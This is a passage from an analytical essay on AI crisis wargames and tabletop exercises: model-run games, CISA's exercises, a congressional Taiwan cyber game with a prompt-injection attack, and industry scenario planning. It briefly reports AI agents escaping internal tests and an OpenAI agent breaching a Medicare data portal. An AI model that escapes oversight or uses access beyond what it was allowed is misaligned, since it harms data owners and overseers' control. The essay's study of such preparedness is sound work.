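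Matlin and Riedl's central worry is that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then becomes true in the game. They name five failure modes, illustrated here with hypothetical examples:

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A minister who already wants a blockade presents 200 model-run games as neutral advice |
| Adjudication opacity | The model rules that the blockade works, and nobody can find out why |
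| Role collapse | The models playing Beijing and Washington begin to argue like the same American analyst |
| Escalation-through-adjudication | Both sides order patrols, and the adjudicating model writes that one side opened fire |
| Failure of strategic imagination | No run includes the unusual offer that a real opponent would make |

In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models seem to have reproduced history instead of responding to the situation. There has been no AGI crisis to reproduce, so a model might draw on the closest familiar story, perhaps the Cold War or a science-fiction novel, and the organisers would find this harder to notice.

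Matlin and Riedl think open-ended games should be used today to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions, because a game can expose a failure even though passing it does not prove that an agent is safe. They support using these games to study how models behave, rather than banning them, but they oppose basing policy on models as substitutes for people.

People who use models for cheap exploration can reply that they ask much less of them than Matlin and Riedl fear. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw probabilities from their runs and value the range of outcomes instead. Panda and Reddie would have models write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions and sort through notes, while people make the decisions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI could help people think differently about escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf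 Large Language Models* goes further and argues that demands to restrict such uses are premature, because the American government already uses the models and simple measures can make them less escalatory.

League and Dawson add that the standard should be human play, not perfection. This is fair, since nobody wrote a safety case for SIGMA or RAND's exercises, and human adjudicators can be opaque too. But every copy of a model has the same biases, while people usually differ, so a mistake that one human group might make could appear in all 500 model-run games and look like a robust finding.

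The need for a safety case should depend on what an official takes from the games. If a data-centre shutdown cuts off a hospital in one of 500 games, an engineer can check whether that could happen, so it matters little whether the players were realistic. If the official instead reports that shutdown orders led to war in 12 per cent of games, that figure is informative only if the models, the prompt and the adjudicator are all realistic, and Matlin and Riedl are right to demand evidence for each.

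Even the hospital example could be used for decision laundering, because an official with 500 transcripts can probably find one to support almost any policy. Organisers can make this harder by writing down the question and the number of runs before they start, then publishing every transcript. This would take little work, and critics could then check whether the hospital kept its power in the other 499 games.

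## Exercises for legislators, agencies and AI companies

Language models cannot replace the players in a rehearsal, because a rehearsal lets the people who would handle a real crisis practice. Robert Levine complained that crisis games combine invented events with invented people. In a rehearsal the events are still invented, but the people are real, provided they play their own jobs.

### What counts as success

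Suppose an AI company and a government agency rehearse their response to the theft of a model. The company's head of security calls the number in the response plan, learns that the office closed last year, and takes three hours to find the right official. A rehearsal should at least find gaps like this one. In *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary for CyberScoop, Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that agencies need realistic exercises because checklists and response plans alone do not expose such gaps.

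Finding the gap helps only if somebody then fixes it. The agency has to correct the number, name a deputy for when the official is on holiday, and tell the other companies. The two organisations then have to try again, preferably at night and with different staff, to find out whether the new arrangement works. If the call now takes ten minutes, the rehearsals have improved a step that will matter in a real theft.

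This standard is easier to meet than the one for research games, because the scenario does not have to resemble the actual crisis. A wrong telephone number in a response plan, for example, would do as much harm in a flood as in the rehearsed scenario. But a rehearsal that finds no gaps is hard to interpret, since the plan may be good or the scenario may have been too easy.

### CISA's exercises and the playbook

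The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went through most of these steps in 2024. On 13 June, more than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated security incident that involved an AI system. Participants included OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the National Security Agency. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. Participants worked on how their organisations would respond and what they would tell each other.

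The clearest gain, though modest, was in knowing whom to contact after an AI incident. Clayton Romans, an associate director at CISA, said the exercise helped the agency work out its contacts at companies and helped the companies work out theirs in government. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), which carried his comments, also reported that the lessons would go into a playbook.

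CISA tested a draft of that playbook at another exercise in the autumn. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the participants were AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their systems. Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, hosted the event in San Francisco. The exercise simulated an incident aimed at the financial sector. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) traced much of the finished playbook to feedback from the two exercises.

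CISA's playbook came out in January 2025, slightly later than planned. It describes how companies can voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, and what CISA may do with the information. About 150 specialists took part in the exercises that shaped it. This is good evidence that the exercises led to a document, and testing a draft before publication was sensible. It is harder to know how much the exercises improved the text. To show that, CISA would need to publish the draft alongside the final version and mark the testers' changes.

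The exercises may also have missed the main obstacle to sharing information. In *Thoughts*, Lucas, an AI security specialist who supports CISA's programme, praises the June exercise but considers "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve as a whole. Companies may already have ways to share information but stay silent because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. Those expected to share include firms that are one another's customers, suppliers and competitors, and even government agencies sometimes struggle to share data among themselves.

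This objection is strong because companies in a tabletop exercise face no real consequences for reporting a break-in or for staying silent. Admitting to an imaginary break-in, for example, loses them no customers. CISA could make the choice harder by privately telling one company that a report would delay its next product or expose it to a lawsuit, and then see whether it still reports the break-in. If it does not, a better list of contacts would not help much, and the government might need to offer legal protection or make reporting compulsory.

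Lucas also doubts that an AI security incident differs much from any other cyber incident, and suspects that banks and hospitals could adapt their existing procedures. Organisers could test this in an exercise by giving half of the teams the new playbook and the other half the ordinary procedures for a cyberattack, then comparing how quickly each half warned the right people.

There appears to be no public account of anyone using the playbook in a real incident. CISA promised regular updates, but there seems to be no revised edition. In September 2025, the agency's page about the series still listed only the two exercises from 2024 and said their lessons would be put into a playbook in the future, though the page may have been out of date. A company that reports a break-in has little reason to publicize it, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody uses the playbook. CISA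 could clear this up without naming any company by publishing how many reports it receives each year and how many lead to a warning.

### A Taiwan crisis for members of Congress

On 21 July 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China played a war game about Chinese cyberattacks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, organised it. According to CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), the game covered AI-enabled threats to infrastructure and what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking. The players included the Republicans Michael McCaul, Michael Guest and Eli Crane and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández.

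The scenario begins in the summer of 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan. American officials cannot tell whether Beijing is applying pressure, imposing a blockade under another name or about to invade. Intelligence analysts then suspect Chinese hackers of attacking the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need to reach the Pacific. Some attacks cause disruption at once, while others seem intended to keep a way in for later. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), a story that Nextgov also ran, lists the main choices that members faced:

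- which networks to defend first
- how closely to work with the companies that run them
- whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse

The AI-related attacks included interference with cargo-routing software and a misinformation campaign. The last attack was a prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them instead of its owner's.

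The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) describes a war game in which an AI agent ran the Chinese side's attacks. The agent had trained on public information about American and Chinese cyber strategies and on academic research. It could give members of Congress an opponent that reacted to them, which RAND's scripted exercises lack. But it may have played China as American scholars imagine it, and members would find it hard to tell if China would actually act differently.

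McCaul, who led the members' participation, said afterwards that he was not sure the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of agents like the one in the game. He wanted to explore including cyber weapons in the arms that the United States sells to other countries or helps them buy. He also said Taiwan was ill-prepared for a war, both militarily and against cyberattacks.

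The remark about AI agents is the only one of these lessons that clearly came from playing the game. The published scenario concerns attacks on American transport, so it could hardly have tested Taiwan's defences, and McCaul may well have held his view on Taiwan before he arrived. The committee also quotes him as wanting a "decisive American lead in the AI race", but he had warned before play began that China was only three to five months behind. The lessons may still be right, but the game adds little support for most of them.

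The members also played officials and policy advisers in the executive branch, but in a real crisis no member of the House would decide whether to protect a port in California before a railway in Texas. Levine's objection to invented people therefore applies here too. The exercise can still teach members what problems those officials would face, which is useful because members write the officials' budgets.

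An exercise closer to legislators' real work would have them play Congress. The facilitator might tell them that the president wants emergency powers over private railways by Friday, that the railway companies object, and that nobody can yet prove who carried out the attack. Members would have to agree on a text, decide when the powers expire, and work out which committee has jurisdiction. If two committees both claimed the bill, they could settle the dispute that week rather than during a war.

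Reporters received a summary of the scenario just before the game started, then had to leave so that members could speak candidly. The public therefore knows a good deal about the scenario but almost nothing about what the members chose. In April 2023, the China committee had let the Associated Press watch its own Taiwan game, and The Independent carried the report. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, concluded that the United States should arm Taiwan "to the teeth", partly because the game had indicated that nobody could resupply the island once fighting began, as the South China Morning Post reported. That conclusion also depended on the game's rules, but an observer in the room could at least ask about them.

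### AI companies prepare for a revolt

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report, describes top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other, unnamed AI companies privately working through scenarios for what Congress might do after a disaster. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. It could start with AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with someone finding a new way to misuse a public model. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

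The companies are apparently preparing mainly for the political aftermath. Their planners assume that Democrats, stronger after the November midterm elections, would move fast to shut AI down. They also expect a shutdown to be difficult, because Congress understands AI poorly, the economy relies on the money going into AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download many capable models. The planning includes testing worst cases but concentrates on educating members of Congress. The executives think regulation has no chance of passing now and want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe.

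Nearly all of this comes from people whom Curi does not name. On the record, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed only that the company holds preparedness exercises in which teams discuss "a range of potential scenarios", and said that OpenAI does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. The spokesperson did not mention a public revolt or Congress. Anthropic declined to comment. It is therefore unclear how many exercises the companies have held, who took part, or whether any company changed a plan as a result. It is also unclear whether "gaming out" a scenario meant a facilitated tabletop exercise or an informal conversation among executives.

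If the report is right, a company could succeed at this rehearsal without making a disaster less likely. Participants in RAND's Day After exercises finish by considering what the government could have done beforehand, whereas Curi's sources evidently put more weight on what Congress will do next. Educating legislators early is still worthwhile, since a bill written in a panic is likely to be bad. But in 1964, officials had no alternative to a bombing plan that had failed in a game, so they kept to it. A Congress with no plan of its own might likewise adopt whatever draft the companies had ready, which is another reason for members to rehearse the aftermath themselves.

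Companies also need to practice for the first hours of an incident, before politicians get involved. Night-shift staff have to know who is authorized to switch off a model and how to warn a hospital that depends on it. Curi reports that a proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI has support from both parties, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. A company can at least use an exercise to test whether it can turn off its own systems.

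### Rehearsals outside the United States

In October 2026 the G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026). Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plan after a meeting in Bangkok, but *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that officials had not set a date. Sellers points out that the planned scenarios look much like the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. The organisers could therefore use the insurers' estimates of how far an outage would spread instead of relying on a facilitator's guess.

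Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have taken part in exercises simulating a crisis involving the misuse of AI. Shamir and colleagues report that the players asked for regular reviews of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were to attacks using AI. One way to judge the exercises is by whether any of the three governments starts these reviews.

Britain's AI Security Institute helped to develop those exercises, but the British government has been vaguer about its own preparations. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked what mechanisms coordinated the government's preparedness for a loss of control over AI. The minister, whose reply appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the institute's research and up to £27 million of funding for alignment projects, but named no exercise or coordinating mechanism. Such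 research may make a loss of control less likely, but it does not establish how ministers would coordinate a response if one began.

Another minister was asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of dangers, would include such scenarios. In an answer also on Parallel Parliament, the minister made no commitment and noted that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem rather than a sudden event. The label matters for rehearsals because a chronic risk, unlike a flood, has no particular start that an emergency planner can stage.

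Britain plans a 2027 exercise to test the refreshed Government War Book, one of its general emergency plans, against hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking (Langford, 2026, *Britain's biggest home defence drill named Albiston Shadow*). The test seems overdue, judging by the headline of Harding (2026), *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*. The drill is not specifically about AI, but the organisers could add an AI incident at little extra cost. For example, an AI system that the emergency services rely on could start giving false reports. The organisers would then learn whether the War Book gives anyone the authority to switch that system off.

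### Judging a closed exercise

Organisers have good reasons to hold these exercises in private. Officials will not admit in front of a reporter that they do not know the law, and a public list of gaps would help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out when an exercise went badly or was too easy to teach anybody anything.

Organisers' own publications tend to be of little help. CISA's press release, published the day after the June 2024 exercise, quotes ten people from technology companies. All ten praise the event or the planned playbook, and none names a problem that the exercise revealed. Lucas's short personal post is much more informative because it describes what remained unsolved.

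Organisers could reveal more without giving away secrets. They could announce how many gaps an exercise found, how many they had closed six months later, and when they would test the repairs. An attacker would learn almost nothing from "We found 14 problems and have fixed nine", but a legislator could ask about the other five. An auditor with a security clearance could read the full after-action report and confirm the count. Organisers could also keep a verbatim record and release it after some years, as the Pentagon eventually did with many of its Cold War games. AI companies have no comparable duty to open their archives, so a government would need a law to obtain their records.

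## What the games and workshops can and cannot establish

An auditor can count the gaps an agency has closed since an exercise, but it is much harder to check a claim that a cabinet would blame China for a rogue AI's attack, or that a race to AGI tends to end in war. Wargamers were debating what a game can prove long before the first AGI wargame, and most of their conclusions apply to AGI games too.

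### Knowledge that still needs judgement

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues that games yield loose knowledge because of the kind of problem they suit. An engineer can be very confident about a bridge because the formulas and the strength of the steel are known, but nobody can list all the factors that matter in a war. Rubel calls the knowledge from games "indicative", meaning that it points to possibilities and to potential links between causes and effects. Somebody then has to judge whether those links hold outside the game.

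Some knowledge from games is firmer than that. In one homeland-security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to ask formally for federal help after a disaster, a requirement that applied regardless of the scenario. Rubel similarly argues that when staffs in a game pass orders over working networks, their communication is real even though the battle is imaginary, so researchers can treat records of it much like experimental data. The contacts that companies and officials worked out in CISA's first exercise were also real.

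Some of the AI exercises don't meet Rubel's standards. If the only data are what the participants said, Rubel would not treat the results as those of a game. Wargamers rudely call a discussion that is passed off as a game a BOGSAT, a "bunch of guys sitting around a table". RAND's Day After AGI exercises fail Rubel's test because the players' advice changes nothing. Their findings may still be true, but a reader should judge the best of them as arguments, as if they had appeared in an essay.

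Intelligence Rising fits Rubel's definition of a game, but he would limit what its outcomes can show. When fixed rules decide everything and represent reality well, an analyst can trace the result back to its causes. When umpires decide, they may steer events towards whatever the sponsor wants to examine. Such a game can expose relationships and flaws in plans, but Rubel says it cannot show "who would win". A facilitator sets the odds in Intelligence Rising, so the game cannot show which country would win the race, though it can alert a government to the danger of leading in research while lagging in cyberdefence.

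A game's structure can easily produce its main finding, as happened in the Naval War College's Global game of 2000. A small cell played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed it to decide quickly. This let the commanders below strike first, and they won a crushing victory. The organisers then praised fast, networked command, but Rubel, who had watched the game, thought the leadership's behaviour so unrealistic that their judgement was worthless. An AI exercise could go wrong in the same way if the player acting as president approved every data-centre shutdown within a minute and the report then praised the speed of the shutdown plan.

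Rubel also distrusts counting how many games produce the same result. One large military organisation gave a result more weight the more games it appeared in, but its system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and the same experts kept getting invited. Results can also match for unrelated reasons. A ship might sink in one game because its defences fail, and in another because the umpires want to see how the staff reports a loss. Rubel would rather combine different findings from different games into one picture. That is good advice for Smith and colleagues, who plan to look for trends across RAND's scenarios, but it is too strict for repeated runs of a single scenario, where a count at least describes how players like those taking part behave.

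Counting how often a finding comes up can also hide the most valuable one, which may come up only once. Rubel calls such findings "whispers". Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese fleet's staff played through its plan, and the umpires brought back a carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game. Rubel defends this decision, which historians have treated as self-deception, because the dice had given a very unlikely hit to a type of bomber that rarely hit ships. The real mistake was to ignore somebody's question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese force while it was raiding Midway. The planners didn't even add search flights in the direction of a possible ambush, and the Americans carried one out. In Robot Insurgency, the point about compromised telecommunications was a whisper, raised in one run out of four.

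Rubel thinks sponsors are bad at noticing subtle findings from their own games, and recommends a disinterested sponsor or at least a disinterested analyst. RAND's centre initiated and ran the Robot Insurgency exercises, using its own income and gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND says that donors do not influence its findings. Even so, the finding such a team would be most likely to miss is that its scenario was not worth worrying about, so it would be useful to add an analyst from outside the field.

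### Discovery and prediction

Edward Parson, who came to the subject from environmental policy after building a simulation of a climate agreement, argues in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996) that games are good for discovering questions and overlooked factors but bad for predicting outcomes or testing hypotheses. In a 1990 simulation of reforms to Britain's health service, the new purchasers of care ran short of money and pressed hospitals to lower their quality. This suggested that the real purchasers would need to agree on measures of quality in advance. In a crisis game that Schelling described, a planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much jet fuel as anyone had assumed, because households cooked with kerosene and aircraft could burn it. Neither discovery depended on the players behaving like real ministers, and an official could check the kerosene supply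 with a few telephone calls.

Parson's 1996 book chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?* assesses four uses of games. Parson thought games were most valuable for provoking new ideas and showed some promise for combining knowledge from different fields. He thought complex games were unsuitable for most experiments because organisers cannot repeat them often or hold enough conditions constant. He also doubted that they could teach decision makers the essence of a complicated problem. Using games this way assumes that the designers have built something true and important into the game, and that the decision makers don't already understand the practical side better than the designers do.

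Smith and colleagues cite this chapter to support using games on problems whose structure nobody knows yet. The chapter does support that use, but it offers much less support for their longer-term hope of judging which policies are best once they have enough runs of a scenario.

The weakest part of Parson's account is his view that an exercise should be judged by whether it persuades the researchers and officials who have to use it. He admits that any skilfully run exercise will be vivid and open to many interpretations. If vividness persuades people whether or not a lesson is true, persuasion cannot be the test. Parson relies on a long, critical debriefing to correct for this. A debriefing helps, but its value is limited because everyone in the room has just been through the same story and some of them wrote it.

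### Why games persuade

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, treat that vividness as the source of a game's power. Unlike a novel's reader, who cannot change the plot, a player has to act and take responsibility for what follows, so the experience is closer to real life. Perla and McGrady call this "story-living" and think it prepares leaders for the strain of a crisis even when the real crisis looks nothing like the game.

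Perla and McGrady's evidence is mixed, as they more or less admit. They cite an experiment in which students read one of two accounts of how George Washington became president. Those who read the suspenseful version were slower to confirm that he had been the first president, though they already knew it. Perla and McGrady say this "doesn't prove much". They credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war, but those commanders also had long careers at sea. They also mention a 2004 game at the Federal Emergency Management Agency that did not seem to help the agency cope with Hurricane Katrina.

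There is better evidence that stories influence policy. *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a biological attack, so alarmed President Bill Clinton that he asked intelligence experts how credible it was. The White House ran a wargame on the subject around the same time, in March 1998. After a special cabinet meeting that April, Clinton asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget. Official briefings had evidently impressed him less. The money may have been well spent, but the attack that alarmed him was fictional.

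Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, shows how a vivid story can mislead when it contains an error. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and other players had held senior posts in public health and security. The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too high. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 at a rate of three, chosen here only for comparison. Nunn later told Congress that the players had been "desperate" and that the country was unprepared. The country may well have been unprepared, but the players' desperation came largely from the assumed transmission rate. Other exercises then borrowed some of Dark Winter's assumptions for different diseases.

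The AI games also depend on assumptions like Dark Winter's smallpox transmission rate. In Intelligence Rising, the assumption is the chance that a newly deployed system is unsafe, and in the AI Futures Project's exercise it is the speed at which AI improves. Epidemiologists could compare Dark Winter's rate with real smallpox outbreaks, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to compare with the AI games. An AI game could be wrong by as much as Dark Winter was, and players would have no way to find out.

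### Control groups and many runs

A group of political scientists thinks wargamers have given up on experiments too soon. In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues argued for large sets of game data that other researchers could reproduce and analyse statistically. The obstacle, Andrew Reddie told AFCEA, an association for defence technology professionals, is that nobody can combine the results if one game is about Vietnam and the next is about Korea.

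The group's main attempt to do better is SIGNAL, a game about three fictional countries. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) use it to study whether giving players more precise, lower-yield nuclear weapons makes nuclear use more likely. They randomly assign players to games with or without these weapons and keep everything else the same. Fixed rules replace umpires, whose rulings nobody can replicate exactly, and the online version records every move and message. Thousands of people have played hundreds of games.

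If players with the new weapons use them more often, random assignment makes it unlikely that this is because more aggressive people happened to get them. Repeating a game without random assignment cannot solve this problem, however many times it is run. But Letchford and colleagues had to keep the game simple to get this control, and they say that SIGNAL lacks the immersion of a tactical wargame and the professional policymakers of a seminar game. It can show that a weapon changes how people play SIGNAL, but not whether the weapon would change a president's decision.

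Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that games have high ecological validity, meaning that behaviour in them resembles behaviour in real life. They attribute this to the games being immersive, elite players resembling real decision makers, and players interacting with one another and facing the consequences of their choices. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, admires the argument but points out that a game may be more realistic than a questionnaire and still not realistic enough to show what leaders would do when millions of lives are at stake.

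RAND's exercises lack the last of the four advantages, since their players never face the consequences of their advice.

Rachel Tecott also points out that the three researchers are inconsistent. They tell designers to aim for "realism, not prediction", but they also want games to test theories about what causes leaders to act as they do, and anyone who knew those causes could predict better. Tecott thinks they understate what their method can do, and that a well-designed game, repeated many times, should change a researcher's estimate of how one factor affects another. She is right about this, but such estimates don't show when an attack will come.

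The number of games needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 80 per cent of groups recommend mobilising when they believe China is responsible, and only 20 per cent do when they believe an AI is. About two dozen games, half of each kind, would probably be enough to detect the difference. If the true figures were 40 and 20 per cent, researchers would need about 160 games for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At RAND's usual group size, that is more than 2,000 places to fill. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, enough for a comparison of this size, but it spread them over many scenarios.

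Some wargamers may not welcome the change. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) describes wargaming communities as guild-like and often resistant to social science. Rubel had proposed a guild, hoping that a professional body with agreed standards and a refereed journal would drive out bad games. His proposal is compatible with the change if the guild's standards include publishing the rules, the player list and the number of runs.

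### Five claims and what each needs

Much of the disagreement about games goes away once the claims are separated. Reports on AI exercises make at least five kinds, shown here with invented examples:

| Claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | A rogue AI cuts the government's telephone links | One run, then a check that nothing outside the game rules it out |
| A plan has a gap | The plan relies on an office that has closed | A written plan, one run and a look at the real arrangements |
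| Players of a certain kind tend to act in a certain way | Former officials suspect China first | Many runs of an unchanged scenario, a description of the players and a count |
| Governments will act that way | The cabinet will suspect China first | All of that, plus evidence that such players have matched real governments before |
| An event is likely | A rogue AI will attack within 18 months | Evidence about its causes and how often they occur, which a game does not supply |

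The Ottawa workshop and RAND's eight AGI futures mostly support claims about what is possible, because participants described events instead of acting in them. CISA's exercises were well suited to finding gaps, and so are RAND's, as long as somebody checks the real arrangements afterwards. Pauly's 26 Cold War games are among the best evidence available for how players tend to behave, because they cover many different crises. The language-model tournaments also support claims about tendencies, but only those of the models tested.

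No AI exercise so far supports a claim about what governments will do. Supporting one would require games matched with the real decisions that followed. SIGMA is one famous match. Estimating how often games agree with real decisions, to within ten percentage points either way, would take roughly 100 matched pairs chosen without regard to how they turned out, and there are no such pairs for AGI crises.

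Running more games does not help establish how likely an event is. Robot Insurgency begins with the attack, so a hundred runs would all contain it and would provide no evidence about whether it will happen.

### The arithmetic of few runs

In all four of RAND's runs of Robot Insurgency, players said that cooperation with China would be vital once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible. Four runs are too few to establish with 95 per cent confidence that most similar groups would say the same. Even if only 47 per cent of such groups would say so, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that four independent groups all did (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The 47 per cent figure is called the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound.

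The same reasoning applies to behaviours that never appear in the games. If a behaviour has a true rate of p, the chance of not seeing it in 43 independent games is (1 − p)⁴³. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 6.7 per cent. A behaviour absent from all 43 games could therefore have a true rate of nearly 7 per cent, or about one game in 15.

| Independent runs | Seen every time: true rate could be as low as | Never seen: true rate could be as high as |
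|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 43 | 93% | 7% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

These figures favour the AI exercises because they count every run. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no Intelligence Rising team with radically transformative AI ever delayed deploying it because of imminent safety concerns. The relevant sample is the games in which a team reached that level and could have delayed, rather than all 43. Counting only the 17 games with written forms, and assuming that a team faced the choice in each, would raise the upper bound to 16 per cent.

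The runs also have to be independent. If colleagues from one institute fill several groups and have already discussed the subject with each other, four runs may count as only two, and the lower bound for two out of two is 22 per cent. RAND's small changes to the scenario between runs complicate this further.

The bound applies only to a behaviour that researchers chose to look for before they started. RAND's notetakers write down whatever comes up, and the analysts then look for what recurs. Suppose players might raise any of 100 topics, each with a 40 per cent chance of coming up in any run. The chance that a given topic comes up in all four runs is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent, so two or three of the 100 will do so by luck. Applying the bound to those topics would wrongly put the true rate of each at 47 per cent or more.

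If RAND solved all these problems and ran the scenario 1,000 times, it would know almost exactly how often groups of the kind it invites want to cooperate with Beijing when they play this scenario for two hours. The bounds account only for chance in which groups happened to play. More runs would not make a group of analysts more like a cabinet, or a facilitator's briefing more like a month of contradictory intelligence. The 7 per cent bound has the same limit. It concerns how often teams in Intelligence Rising would delay, and the game leaves out the shareholders, lawyers and safety department that a real company has.

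### Where the errors come from

The designers' first large choice is the scenario. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues decided to "lean into" loss of control. They acknowledged that it is unclear how this danger would appear, but thought it could be large enough to be worth studying. That is a sensible way to choose a research topic, but it means that the prominence of rogue AI in the results reflects the team's priorities rather than anything the players found.

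Designers' omissions are harder to notice. Perla and McGrady call one common omission the "sanitary fantasy", in which nobody on the designers' own side misbehaves. Their example is American soldiers' abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, which damaged America's position in the Arab world. They doubt that anyone designing a game about the Iraq war would have included it. An AI exercise might similarly leave out an American agency that hides its own agent's break-in, or a company that waits months to report an incident it knows about. RAND Europe's exercise avoided some of this by having ministers deal with a company that their own government had funded and praised.

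Facilitators add errors during play. Tecott notes that adjudicators work quickly and out of sight, often with teaching goals as well as research goals, and may push a game towards the outcome they want. Parson adds that designers can give unintentional hints. He also found a temptation, peculiar to exercises that cover decades, to rescue the players with a miraculous technology or social movement. Games about AGI are especially prone to this because players already expect the technology to have extreme effects. A facilitator who is running out of time can have a superintelligence cure every disease or kill everyone, and either result will fit the scenario.

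The players are never a random sample, partly because of how they are recruited. RAND says it began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, added agencies that AGI might affect, and then followed recommendations from invitees and its own experts. It also invited officials who had shown an interest in AI. This is a good way to find informed people, but an official who thinks AGI is a fantasy is unlikely to be recommended or to accept, though he might well be at the real meeting.

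Low stakes distort play in a direction that is difficult to predict. Rubel thinks they make players too aggressive, since nobody dies and players don't need to save forces for after the game. In Cold War games at the Naval War College, American players regularly lost groups of amphibious ships because they left them in exposed positions. Yet the officials in the Berlin crisis games were so cautious that hardly anything happened. This variation makes the error hard to correct for, because a team may launch a missile recklessly since it is only a game, or hold back to protect its reputation in front of colleagues.

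### Scenarios that inflate probabilities

Describing a future in detail can make it seem more likely, even to experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists to estimate the chances of broad outcomes, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and then had them work through more specific scenarios that could lead to each outcome. Their estimates rose so much that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than those committed to one big theory. Foxes were good at imagining how each scenario might come about, and they gave too much weight to too many of them.

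The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose an official puts the chance of a war over AI within ten years at 10 per cent. A workshop then takes her through four routes to war: a misattributed cyberattack, a strike on a data centre, a blockade of Taiwan and an accident with autonomous weapons. Each seems plausible, so she gives each 6 per cent. If the routes don't overlap, her estimates now add up to a 24 per cent chance of war, though she has learned no new facts. Her first estimate may have been wrong because she had never thought about data centres, but she cannot tell from the exercise alone which estimate is better.

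This effect makes it harder to interpret the views of people who have run such games for years. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising became more worried about war after running it dozens of times. They may have noticed a real danger that others miss, or they may be more worried because they have imagined war so often. Organisers can guard against the effect by having participants also describe futures in which little happens, and by requiring the probabilities of all the outcomes to add up to 100 per cent. The Ottawa workshop's AI Stall scenario was a step in this direction.

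### The 2025 exercises and the events of 2026

RAND set the first turn of Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026. That period is over, so readers can compare the scenario with events. No rogue AI killed 26 people in Los Angeles or began taking over the world's factories. Smaller incidents of the same general kinds did occur, most of them somewhat later than RAND had imagined.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The players in Robot Insurgency had wanted ways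 to find out who owned a rogue agent and whether an attack was an accident. Those would be useful in a crisis like the one RAND described, but in the Australian case a rule requiring companies to report such incidents within days would probably have helped more.

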